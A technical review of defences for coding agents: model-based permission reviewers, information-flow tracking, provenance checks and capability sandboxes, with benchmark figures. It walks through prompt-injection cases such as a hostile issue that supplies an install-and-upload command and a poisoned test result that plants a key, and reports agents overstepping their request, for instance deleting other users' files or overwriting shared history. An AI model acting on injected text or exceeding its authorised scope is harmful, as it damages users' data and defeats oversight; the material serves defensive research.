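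People can also miss problems when they review finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent that sometimes produced plausible code with a hidden defect. Participants often missed these defects while feeling confident, but readily noticed code that failed visibly. The experiment was about code quality, not permission prompts. Still, a list of changed files will help only if a harmful change stands out.

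### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode uses a model to make most of these decisions. Anthropic described the design in March 2026:

1. **A probe checks what the agent reads.** It scans files, web pages and command output for attempts to redirect the agent. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the context alongside the text.
2. **Claude Code lets some actions through.** Tools that only read, edits inside the project and actions covered by the user's narrow rules don't need a review. Claude Code suspends rules that it recognises as broad enough to permit almost any command.
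3. **A fast filter examines the rest.** These include shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The filter is a language model that answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. **A second stage reconsiders anything the filter flagged.** The model receives the same material but reasons before it decides.
5. **The agent learns why an action was blocked.** It has to find a safer way and not work around the decision. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user.

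Both stages of the classifier receive only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. When Anthropic added tool results and the agent's explanations, the classifier did worse on real cases in which an agent had gone too far in trying to help. When given only the tool calls, it missed fewer dangers but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Anthropic tested the stages on three sets of actions:

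| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, so it reduces false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. With a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, the agent would be blocked unnecessarily about once in every 12 calls, compared with once in 250 at 0.4%.

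The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents about nine of 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The test also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, because its cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

Anthropic later had the safety company Apollo Research insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After seeing some of the successful attacks, Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo then tested it again, partly with attacks Anthropic had never seen. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

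Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the study with testers because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A model graded the harm, and the figures depend on what the safety systems flagged in each mode.

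These tests all come from Anthropic or from companies working with it. Willison (2026) made this point about Trajectory Labs' test, in which no attack succeeded against auto mode, and asked for more independent confirmation.

### Stretched consent

Anthropic found that the classifier's most common mistake was to recognise a danger but wrongly conclude that the user had consented to it. Suppose a user tells the agent to clean up a pull request, and the agent overwrites the branch's shared history. The user asked for a clean-up but said nothing about replacing history that other people may depend on. The classifier matches the action to the request without checking whether the request covers everything the action will change.

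This is authority drift, in which the classifier treats the user's genuine words as granting more authority than the user gave. A filter for hostile text can't help because none of the text is hostile, and withholding tool results doesn't help because the classifier is misreading the user's own message.

Anthropic already instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and not to treat a question, such as whether something can be fixed, as an order. Anthropic tried rewording these instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A stricter reading of users' requests would presumably block more actions they intended, because people rarely spell out every step.

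A "don't ask again" button can give an agent more permission than the user intended, even when no model misjudges anything. If the Codex user in Zhong and colleagues' example had accepted the offer while approving a one-word change, Codex could have used the same editing command on other files without asking. Salerno and colleagues also warn against tools that learn a user's preferences from repeated approvals. Such a tool could turn clicks made out of habit or because of a deadline into standing permission.

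Codex is stricter when a user overrules its automated reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the override applies only to the exact action that the reviewer denied, for one retry in the same context. The reviewer then checks the retry and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users permit that kind of action. Such a narrow approval leaves little room for drift, but having to give one for every command would tire the user.

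### How OpenAI's Auto-review differs

Auto-review begins with a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections that commands can use. Codex can work freely inside it. When Codex wants to do something the sandbox doesn't allow, a second Codex agent decides whether to allow it, in place of the user. The comparison of the two systems below describes Auto-review as OpenAI documented it in May 2026.

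| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions without a review | Reading, edits inside the project, and whatever the user's narrow rules allow | Whatever the sandbox and the approval settings already allow |
| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The same, plus tool outputs and the agent's visible messages |
| Can it investigate? | No, but Claude Code supplies some facts, such as the state of the repository | Yes, with checks that change nothing, though it rarely does |
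| After repeated refusals | The user decides after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The harness stops the agent's work on the request after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and the automated reviewer received the other 720. It approved 713 and denied 7. In four of those seven cases, Codex found a safer way to continue, so only three actions interrupted a person, whereas manual approval would have required an interruption for all 720.

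In OpenAI's synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. When the injection test also included deletion and tampering, it caught 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that many of these misses weren't serious enough to block. The 90.3% and the 83% that auto mode caught in Anthropic's test don't show which reviewer is better, because Anthropic used real incidents and OpenAI used invented ones.

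OpenAI doesn't present Auto-review as a guarantee, and its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer also doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, where an agent could still delete the user's project files.

### An outside test with vague requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested auto mode with AmPermBench, a set of 128 tasks about running and maintaining software. Every request made the user's aim clear but, by design, left some limit unstated. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far.

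Some of these actions never reached the classifier. When the usual command for a job wasn't available, agents often edited the project's files to get the same result. Auto mode doesn't review such edits, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. Even among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

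Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which came from ordinary work rather than deliberately vague requests. A November 2026 study used the same tasks to examine why the reviewers did so badly.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with Qwen Code. The automated reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. In Codex and Qwen Code, they blocked a slightly larger share of permitted actions than of out-of-scope ones, although this could be chance.

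In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's rules allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so. The agent tried to delete someone else's files, and the reviewer approved. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

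The researchers then added one sentence to each request that stated its limits, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

(Claude Code's starting figure differs from the 54% above because its reviewer was inconsistent. On the same 24 actions, it made 10, 13 and 16 mistakes in three attempts.)

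Stronger models didn't solve the problem. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's barely changed. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

Clear limits also helped the agents. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the extra sentence stating the limits, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The researchers took each sentence from the benchmark's answer key, so it was always correct and complete. The study didn't test what happens when a user forgets a limit or describes it badly, and it included no attacks designed to mislead the reviewers.

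An automated reviewer that can't see tool results may be unable to tell what an action affects. For example, an agent may cancel a job by its number when the name of the job's owner appears only in an earlier search result. When the limits were stated, models that saw only the tool calls missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations, compared with 4% when they also saw tool outputs. Anthropic withholds tool outputs from its classifier, accepting that it will miss some actions for this reason.

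Second, a reviewer may detect that permission is missing but approve the action anyway because it judges the risk acceptable. In one run with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the action was small or reversible.

### When a person should still decide

Wang, Li and Tian argue that human judgment is indispensable because users' requests are imprecise and no model can infer a limit that depends on something only the user knows. They also argue that an attacker may be able to mislead a reviewing model in the same way it misleads the agent. Finally, they point out that none of the 21 products they studied relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That last argument is weaker now that Anthropic has made auto mode the default for most individual plans, a change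 it made in August 2026.

Their argument about missing knowledge is much stronger, and Yang and colleagues' results support it. If a user wants to keep a colleague's files, only that user can say so. But this supports asking the user about limits before the work begins more than it supports asking about every command. A person who knows exactly which files matter may still approve a prompt without noticing that it lists one of them.

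Asking users early isn't enough by itself, since Yan's participants did badly with rules set in advance. Their rules had to cover whole categories, such as every deletion, while the sentences in Yang and colleagues' study applied to one task. It's easier to say which files an agent may delete today than whether it may ever delete anything. Neither study tested whether ordinary users would write good limits for their own tasks.

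For routine work, the evidence favours automated review over frequent prompts. The automated reviewer misses some dangerous actions, but the people in Anthropic's study missed far more. Auto mode was also as reliable late in a session as at the start. Users who have turned off permission checks have even more to gain from automated review.

In a high-stakes change, a single miss can do permanent damage. An automated reviewer that misses 11% of clearly dangerous commands is therefore a poor final check on commands that could delete a company's only copy of a database. Anthropic says that someone who carefully reviews every action may lose protection by switching to auto mode, and it still recommends that people review major changes to production systems themselves.

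To let the user make an informed decision, the harness should show which data the action will affect, who owns it and whether anyone can undo the change. Prompts should also be rare enough that the user still reads them. Auto-review's three interruptions in 10,000 actions suggest this is feasible. None of these studies measured how well experienced developers catch dangerous changes to their own production systems under such conditions, so the case for human review there rests on the developers' knowledge and the damage a mistake could do.

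## Can tracking the origin of data stop injected instructions?

A person or model reviewing an agent's action has to judge whether it looks harmful, and attackers can make a harmful action look routine. A harness can avoid that judgment by recording where data came from and checking, before a sensitive action, whether untrusted text could have influenced the agent's choice. The result doesn't depend on how convincing the text is. However, coding agents read so much untrusted text that this check can block most of their work.

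### Labels for trust and secrecy

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and enforces rules about where the data may go. Dorothy Denning published the standard mathematical model in 1976. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for agents that gives each piece of data two labels. One marks the data as trusted or untrusted, depending on its source, and the other lists who may read it.

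When software combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind:

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

{Ana, Ben, Carla} ⊔ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

The symbol ⊔ stands for this combination, which mathematicians call a join. Combining data can lower its trust level or the number of people who may read it, but can never raise either.

The harness then permits a sensitive action only if the details of the action and everything in the context when the model chose it came from trusted data. It lets data leave only if every recipient is on the list of readers. Some policies allow data to leave if either condition holds, since a user may decide to share a secret as long as no outsider influenced the decision.

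Data can influence an action without appearing in it, which specialists call an implicit flow. For example, a program might delete a folder only if an issue mentions Windows. The delete command contains no text from the issue, but the issue determines whether it runs. *Filament* (2026) explains that in a conventional program, everything inside a conditional branch takes on the label of the condition, and the earlier label returns when the branch ends. A language model's decisions have no visible branches, so the harness can't determine which sentence in the context led to a tool call. It has to treat every sentence as a possible cause, so the whole context takes the strictest labels of anything in it.

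### An issue supplies a file path and a command

Suppose a company keeps its code private but has a public issue tracker. A developer asks the agent to fix the bug described in one issue. The issue's author, a stranger, names the file that supposedly contains the bug and gives a command to run before testing. The company's policy lets the agent read and edit the project's source files regardless of the labels, but treats installing software and contacting outside servers as sensitive.

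| Step | What the agent proposes | Labels on the context | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch the issue | Trusted, public | Allowed. The issue's text makes the context untrusted |
| 2 | Open the file at the path in the issue | Untrusted, public | Allowed. The code makes the context private to the team |
| 3 | Edit that file | Untrusted, private | Allowed. The edited file becomes untrusted |
| 4 | Run the issue's command, which installs a package and uploads a log | Untrusted, private | Refused |

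The harness can apply both rules without determining whether the package is malicious. The installation fails the first rule because the agent chose it with a stranger's text in its context. The upload fails that rule for the same reason, and it fails the second because the receiving server isn't on the list of readers.

For the same reason, the policy would block a harmless command, and even an installation that the agent thought of on its own after step 1, because nothing can show that the issue had no influence. The policy does allow the agent to open the file that a stranger chose, because the agent could hardly fix a reported bug without following the report.

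### One model plans and another reads

A harness can keep the planning context trusted by excluding untrusted text from it. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes doing this with two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes data between them.

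Willison's example is a request to summarise an email. The privileged model issues a command to fetch the latest email, and the controller stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model's next command is to summarise VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, the controller stores it as VAR2, and the privileged model issues a command to display VAR2 to the user. The privileged model receives only the two names, so a hostile sentence in the email can't reach it.

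Willison allowed an exception when the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can verify that the model's answer is one of them and pass it on. He still thought the design was "pretty bad" because it would be complicated to build and unpleasant to use.

It also had a gap, which researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out two years later. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes their example, in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document at the address in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so anyone who can write in the notes can substitute a different one. The attacker can't add a step to the plan but can still have the document sent to the wrong person.

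### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, DeepMind's 2025 system, closes this gap by tracking the data as well as protecting the plan. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and records what each value was derived from. If the program takes an address from an email, the address inherits the email's untrusted status. Before the program sends a message, a rule checks the address against those the user trusts, and the harness can ask the user about an unknown one.

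*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced FIDES, which keeps more of the usual agent loop. FIDES adds a tool result directly to the planning context if doing so doesn't change the context's labels. If the result would make the labels stricter, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can therefore read more than in Willison's design. It can also have a stored value inspected, and constrained decoding limits the form of the answer.

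Both systems did well on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" the benchmark. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the user had asked the assistant to make a payment according to a document that the attacker had changed. The other counted as a success only because the assistant quoted hotel reviews word for word. FIDES's developers excluded two injections as outside the scope of its policies, including the one with the hotel reviews.

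CaMeL's security policy checks also kept it from completing many tasks. When Garby and colleagues reran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the checks off, it completed 66.7% with GPT-5.2 and 70.8% with MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 37.5% with either model, although no attack succeeded in any run that finished.

### Why coding is harder

None of AgentDojo's tasks needs a shell, as Kim and colleagues point out, so its results are weak evidence about coding agents. A banking assistant can often plan a payment before it reads anything untrusted, but a coding agent fixing a failing test has to read the failure report to choose which file to open, and then read the code to write the repair. If the planning model never sees text from the repository, another model has to make most of the important decisions.

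*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that labels marking where data came from can get lost when a model paraphrases or combines its inputs, as it does when it summarizes earlier context to save space. Treating everything derived from untrusted text as untrusted avoids this loss but can keep the agent from doing much of its useful work.

*AgentKernel* (2026) describes a choice between tracking the origin of data with one label for a whole session and with a separate label for each remembered item. A session label can't miss an influence, but it marks everything as untrusted after the agent reads a single hostile page. Labels for each item are more useful, but a skilled attacker may blur the boundaries between items so that one gets too lenient a label. AgentKernel uses labels for each item despite this risk, and relies on separate limits on what the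 agent can execute.

Shell commands add a further problem because the harness can't reliably predict what a command will do. A short command to run the tests may start dozens of programs, read files that many contributors wrote, and contact a server. A simple tracker has to assume that every command may read untrusted data and send data out.

### Tracking what a shell command reads

Flowsh, a shell that Kim and colleagues published in November 2026, observes each command while it runs. A monitor in the operating system records which files the command opens, and a proxy records which servers it contacts. Leaving aside a term for stored variables, the command's label is

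L(command) = L(context) ⊔ L(files opened) ⊔ L(servers contacted)

Flowsh holds back all file changes until the command has finished, then checks them against the policy. It has to check a network request before sending it, because nobody can take back data that a server has received. Any output or changed file gets the command's label. Flowsh stores that label with the file, so a later session inherits it even if the agent's context no longer shows where the text came from.

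Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, and the agent attempted each task three times. They compared Flowsh with an agent without tracking and with a simple tracker that treated all shell output as untrusted and private. They used two settings, one where an ideal approver answered requests and one where nobody was available to approve anything.

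| Set-up | Completed with an approver | Approvals per completed task | Completed without an approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tracking | 77.5% | 9.7 | 77.9% |
| Simple tracking | 67.8% | 9.4 | 21.3% |
| Flowsh | 67.8% | 0.4 | 61.8% |

Observing commands therefore removed nearly all the approval requests that simple tracking needed, with no loss of completed tasks. Some of the remaining gap arose because Flowsh ends every program when its command finishes. This caused 21 runs to fail because they needed something like a web server to keep running. Tasks also took 17% to 34% longer overall.

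In this test, however, task files and package repositories were labeled as trusted from the start. In a real project, much of that material comes from contributors and dependencies, so a cautious team would mark more of it as untrusted and get more refusals.

The researchers tested attacks in 19 cases based on work such as sorting issues and scheduling meetings. As soon as hostile text reached the model, they gave the attacker complete control of the model's output. Flowsh still blocked all 40 attack runs without any approvals. This test is much harder than measuring whether a model resists a set of known attacks, because the result doesn't depend on the model's resistance.

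But every attacker in the test wanted either to overwrite a protected file or to send out private data. The policy allowed untrusted edits inside the task's own folder, so it would not have blocked an attacker from weakening the project's source code there.

### Gaps in CaMeL's tracking

A tracker protects only against influences it records, and Garby and colleagues found several that CaMeL misses. For example, a variable can reveal a secret by staying the same. Suppose a program changes a public variable if the user's bank balance is low. If the variable hasn't changed, the balance must be high, but CaMeL makes the variable's label stricter only when the change happens. An unchanged variable therefore stays labeled public, and the program can send it to anyone.

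A second gap is outside the interpreter. When a plan fails, an ordinary Python loop that CaMeL doesn't track starts another attempt. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit of it, and repeated attempts could reveal all of it. The researchers also found that inserting an untrusted value into fixed text made the value trusted. This may be the most serious of the three gaps for prompt injection, because programs insert values into text all the time.

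Their alternative is the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. Every value and every conversation with a model carries a label. A program can copy a conversation, clear it, or ask a question in a copy that it then discards, so programmers can build the two-model design themselves or choose a different one.

The researchers proved a property called noninterference for every program in the language and had the proof checker Lean verify it. Consider two runs whose inputs differ only in data that a certain observer isn't allowed to see. Let μ and ν be the probability distributions of what the observer sees at the end of each run. If both runs always finish, μ and ν are identical. Otherwise,

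Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (d_μ + d_ν) / 2

where Δ is the statistical distance between the distributions and each d is the probability that the run doesn't finish. So the observer can learn something from whether a run stops, but nothing else. The same theorem covers trust. If only untrusted inputs change, the results that the language labels as trusted stay the same, apart from the chance that a run doesn't finish.

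The researchers built an agent called Randori to test whether the language was practical. It writes a program for the user's task and tries it on invented data first, so error messages from failed attempts can't bring in hostile text. It runs the program on real data only after that. Across three models, attackers succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the tasks without attacks, twice the rate of CaMeL with its checks on.

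The labels are only partly responsible for this result. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that a program written for the user's task would never call. Planning before reading would usually stop those attacks without labels. Coding agents can't rely on that advantage as much, and rehearsing with invented data would probably be difficult in an unfamiliar repository.

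### Checking an action against the request

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines provenance tracking with a check of what the user authorised, and runs immediately before each tool call. One part keeps a graph of where data came from and where it went. If untrusted or protected data could reach an unsafe action, this part looks for a point where it can break the path. The other part translates the user's request into limits on resources, arguments, budget and time, and checks the action's concrete effects against those limits.

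Li and colleagues ran PACE on eight benchmarks. In the AgentDojo results below, each cell shows the success rate of the most effective group of attacks, followed by the share of tasks completed.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0%, 62.6% | 0.3%, 35.1% | 0%, 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8%, 75.7% | 28.1%, 60.0% | 5.1%, 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100%, 73.8% | 36.1%, 57.0% | 8.1%, 72.1% |

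CaMeL did much worse against attacks here than in Garby and colleagues' test. The two teams used different models, tasks and set-ups, so the reason isn't clear. Attacks on WASP, a benchmark of web tasks, succeeded more often with FIDES than with no defence, which may mean FIDES was a poor fit for the benchmark.

An ablation study compared parts of PACE on a subset of the cases. In the test with Qwen on AgentDojo, knowing what the user had authorised was more useful than knowing where the data came from. Breaking paths reduced successful attacks from 37.4% to zero, but it also reduced completed tasks from 76.8% to 13.6%. Checking effects against the user's request also reduced successful attacks to zero, and the agent still completed 64.6% of its tasks. Li and colleagues attribute most of PACE's security to the check against the user's request.

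That check may be less effective for coding, where requests are often vague. A request to fix a bug doesn't say which packages the agent may install, and automated reviewers did badly when users didn't state such limits. PACE's results were also uneven. In the ablation, which used part of another benchmark, AgentDyn, the complete system cut the completion rate from 66.7% to 33.3%.

PACE's mathematical guarantee also doesn't cover the version tested. The guarantee requires the harness to keep every path broken, but the tested version could restore a blocked call if the user's request authorised it. PACE can miss copied secrets that the agent has paraphrased, translated or split up.

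*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) presents ProvenanceGuard, which deals with agents' mistakes rather than attacks. It uses a language model to check whether each proposed tool call suits the task, whether every detail in the call has a basis in the context, and whether the agent has picked one of several possible meanings without asking. Compared with simply asking a model to judge, ProvenanceGuard reduced the average error rate on unwanted actions across 11 models from 44.3% to 2.1% on one benchmark and from 32.4% to 18.7% on another. On the second benchmark, it also interrupted fewer successful runs, 13.0% instead of 31.2%.

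ProvenanceGuard could help with an agent that exceeds its user's request, but it's a poor defence against injection because it accepts earlier tool results as evidence. A path or command in a hostile issue could count as that evidence. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), points out that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it.

In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai and colleagues (2026) present NeuroTaint, which is designed to reconstruct how untrusted text reached a sensitive action. It works from the agent's log after the agent has finished. NeuroTaint first compares wording and meaning, which can reveal a paraphrase. If that finds nothing, it removes or changes the suspect text and tests whether the agent would still have chosen the same action. It also follows text that the agent saved in one session and used in another.

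On 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the real influences, and 92.1% of its reports were correct. Its combined score (F1) was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. The comparison favours NeuroTaint because Cai and colleagues built the benchmark around the kinds of influence it targets, and because FIDES is designed to block actions rather than explain them afterwards. NeuroTaint is probably most useful for investigating incidents. It can't prevent them because its audit starts after the action has happened.

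### When everything becomes untrusted

The main objection to information-flow control is that labels only get stricter, a problem researchers call label creep. In the failing-test example, the first test report contains other people's text, so the agent makes every later decision in an untrusted context. If the policy then blocks all consequential actions, the agent can't do its job.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how much dividing work among several agents would limit the spread of strict labels. They used random tasks of 4 to 20 tool calls and no language models. The labels spread less when agents could pass data to each other directly, when there were more agents, and when one agent handled most of the sensitive tools. But no arrangement stopped the spread, and the best-connected ones had far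 more links to monitor. The researchers conclude that a workable system also needs a way to relax labels.

Endorsement means marking untrusted data as trusted. Randori may include endorsements in its program, but it has to write them before it sees any untrusted data. Without endorsements, its completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. Endorsement also allowed the only two successful attacks. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Banning endorsement would have blocked both attacks, but also the payments the user wanted.

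A narrower approach is to endorse only values from a short list. If untrusted text can only choose among n options, the attacker controls at most log₂ n bits. In the worked example, the harness could require the path to match one of the project's 500 source files. The stranger would then control about nine bits, enough to choose a file but not to add an instruction.

However, the number of bits is a poor guide to the possible harm. Whether a security check passed is a single bit, and some of the attackers on GitHub wanted to falsify that kind of result. Most of what a coding agent needs from a repository also won't fit on a short list.

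A sub-agent can handle longer text. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a sub-agent reads untrusted data and returns its answer as a labelled value. The main agent can pass this value on without reading it, so the main agent's label stays the same. Unlike Willison's quarantined model, the sub-agent can use tools, but under tighter restrictions once it has read untrusted data. However, Garby and colleagues report that an implementation of this approach completed 15 of 21 messaging tasks with its policies off and only 8 with them on. According to its developers, many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

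The other option is to ask the user. Flowsh makes this more practical by asking less often. In 39 of the 45 attack runs with an approver, its first request was about the attack, so the user would not have had to approve harmless requests first. But the approver in these tests always refused attacks and approved everything else. Real users are less reliable, as Anthropic's study with testers showed. Flowsh can show the user which files would change and where data would go, but Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether people make better decisions with that information.

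Their results also show that label creep blocks the most runs when a task needs both untrusted and private data. Without an approver, Flowsh completed 6 of 27 such runs, compared with all 18 that used only trusted data and all 6 that used untrusted but public data. A team could therefore avoid many refusals by keeping private data out of jobs that process untrusted text, but a developer working on a private codebase with public dependencies can't easily separate the two.

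### What a guarantee covers

A proof of noninterference shows that changing the untrusted data can't change certain actions, provided the labels are correct, the system tracks every relevant flow, and the policy checks every action that matters. Such a proof is stronger than a low attack success rate because it covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

Each condition can fail. If a team marks a package repository as trusted, any malicious package in it is labeled trusted too. CaMeL's interpreter didn't track the flow of data through its retry loop. A policy that protects start-up files but omits the deployment script leaves that script open to change. The guarantee also doesn't cover endorsed data, since endorsement deliberately lets that data influence trusted actions.

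Even if all three conditions hold, the guarantee doesn't ensure that the untrusted data is true. In the worked example, the stranger might falsely report that the login module rejects valid users because its expiry check is too strict. The agent then opens the right file and loosens the check, which is the kind of edit the developer asked for and the policy allows. Garby and colleagues think information-flow control can't handle such cases, because someone has to judge whether the text is believable. The edited file still keeps its untrusted label, so the harness can require a person to review the change before it is merged, though people often miss plausible defects in an agent's code.

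## How much harm can narrow permissions and sandboxes prevent?

An agent that acts on a false bug report can do only as much damage as its permissions allow. Most coding agents have far more permission than they need because they work with ambient authority. Under ambient authority, naming a file or a command is enough to use it. If the model puts the path of a password file in a tool call, the operating system opens the file just as it would for the user. An agent fixing a login test doesn't need that file, or the user's other projects and cloud accounts, but it can reach them all.

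The usual remedy is least privilege, a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. A program should have only the permissions its job requires. It is hard to work out which permissions a coding agent needs, because the agent often learns what its job involves only by reading the code.

### Two rules of thumb

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an agent is dangerous if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can then use the untrusted content to instruct the agent what to fetch and where to send it. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Willison advises users to avoid the combination rather than rely on filters, because a filter that stops 95% of attacks would count as a failure in web security. GitHub's MCP server, which Invariant Labs attacked, provided all three in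 a single tool.

The trifecta covers only theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other kinds of harm. It lists three properties:

- [A] the agent processes untrustworthy input
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent may have at most two of these in one session. An agent that needs all three must have human supervision or another reliable check.

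The two rules give different answers for the failing-test example. Suppose the code is private and the agent has no network access, so it can't send anything out. The trifecta is then incomplete. But the agent still reads other people's text, sees private code and edits files, so the Rule of Two requires supervision. It requires supervision for nearly every useful session on a private codebase, and people who supervise agents approve almost everything.

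Meta's own coding example avoids the problem by giving up [A], untrusted input. An internal agent works on production systems, and a filter lets it read only material written by people the company trusts. That could work for a company with a closed codebase, but the maintainers of a public project run triage agents to read what strangers write.

Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* that Meta's diagram marks the combination of [A] and [C] as safe. An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to anything private. Meta describes its rule as a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute for it. Both rules also treat a session as a single unit, so they can't give different permissions to the sub-agent that runs the tests and the one that edits the code.

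### CapScope's three rules

Bouras and colleagues built CapScope, which runs on Pi, an open-source coding agent. CapScope checks each tool call against a list of permissions that the harness keeps outside the model's context. Each agent and sub-agent has its own list, called a store.

A permission is written Cap[e, φ], where e is a type of effect (reading, writing or executing) and φ is a test that the details of the call must pass, such as whether a path is inside a certain folder. The harness works out where a path leads before testing it, so a link can't disguise the destination. It also splits compound commands and tests each part, so permission to run pytest, a Python testing program, doesn't cover another command joined to it.

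Three rules govern these permissions.

**Mint** creates them. Before the agent reads any of the project's contents, a separate model call receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts what the task will need. Ordinary software validates the prediction and freezes it as the ceiling for the whole task. If I is the trusted input, P the trusted policy and D the ceiling, which starts empty, then

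P(I) = C, and D becomes D ∪ C

The main agent's own store can be much smaller than the ceiling. It may be allowed only to read.

**Derive** passes permissions on. When an agent delegates part of the task, it requests a set of permissions C′ for the sub-agent. The harness grants those that fit under the ceiling and drops the rest:

Σ_sub = {c′ ∈ C′ : c′ ⪯ c for some c ∈ D}

Here Σ_sub is the sub-agent's store, and c′ ⪯ c means c′ allows the same type of effect as c, with no wider scope. If a sub-agent delegates further, its own store limits what it can grant.

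**Invoke** checks each call. A call to tool t with arguments a runs only if the store Σ of the agent making the call contains a permission that covers it:

Cap[e, φ] ∈ Σ, with effect(t) = e and φ(a) true

Only Mint can grant permissions, and it finishes before any text from the repository reaches a model. Derive can only narrow them. Injected text can therefore change what an agent requests, but it can't give the agent permissions beyond those Mint granted. A user may approve an extra permission during the task, which counts as a new Mint, but Bouras and colleagues turned this option off in their experiment.

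### A poisoned test result

Bouras and colleagues' planted test fixture, with its false notice about a security key, is a useful example here too. The user has asked for a fix to the login module. The permission ceiling lets agents read anywhere in the project, write in the source folder, and run two checking programs. The main agent gives one sub-agent, the runner, permission to read the tests and run pytest. A second, the patcher, will later get permission to edit the source.

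The runner makes three calls. The table compares CapScope with a fixed list of forbidden actions and with a policy written for this task but shared by all the agents.

| The runner's call | Fixed list | Shared task policy | CapScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the test file | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Run the tests, which brings the false notice into its context | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
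| Write the attacker's key into the source | Allowed, because nothing on the list forbids it | Allowed, because the repair requires writing in that folder | Blocked, because the runner has no permission to write |

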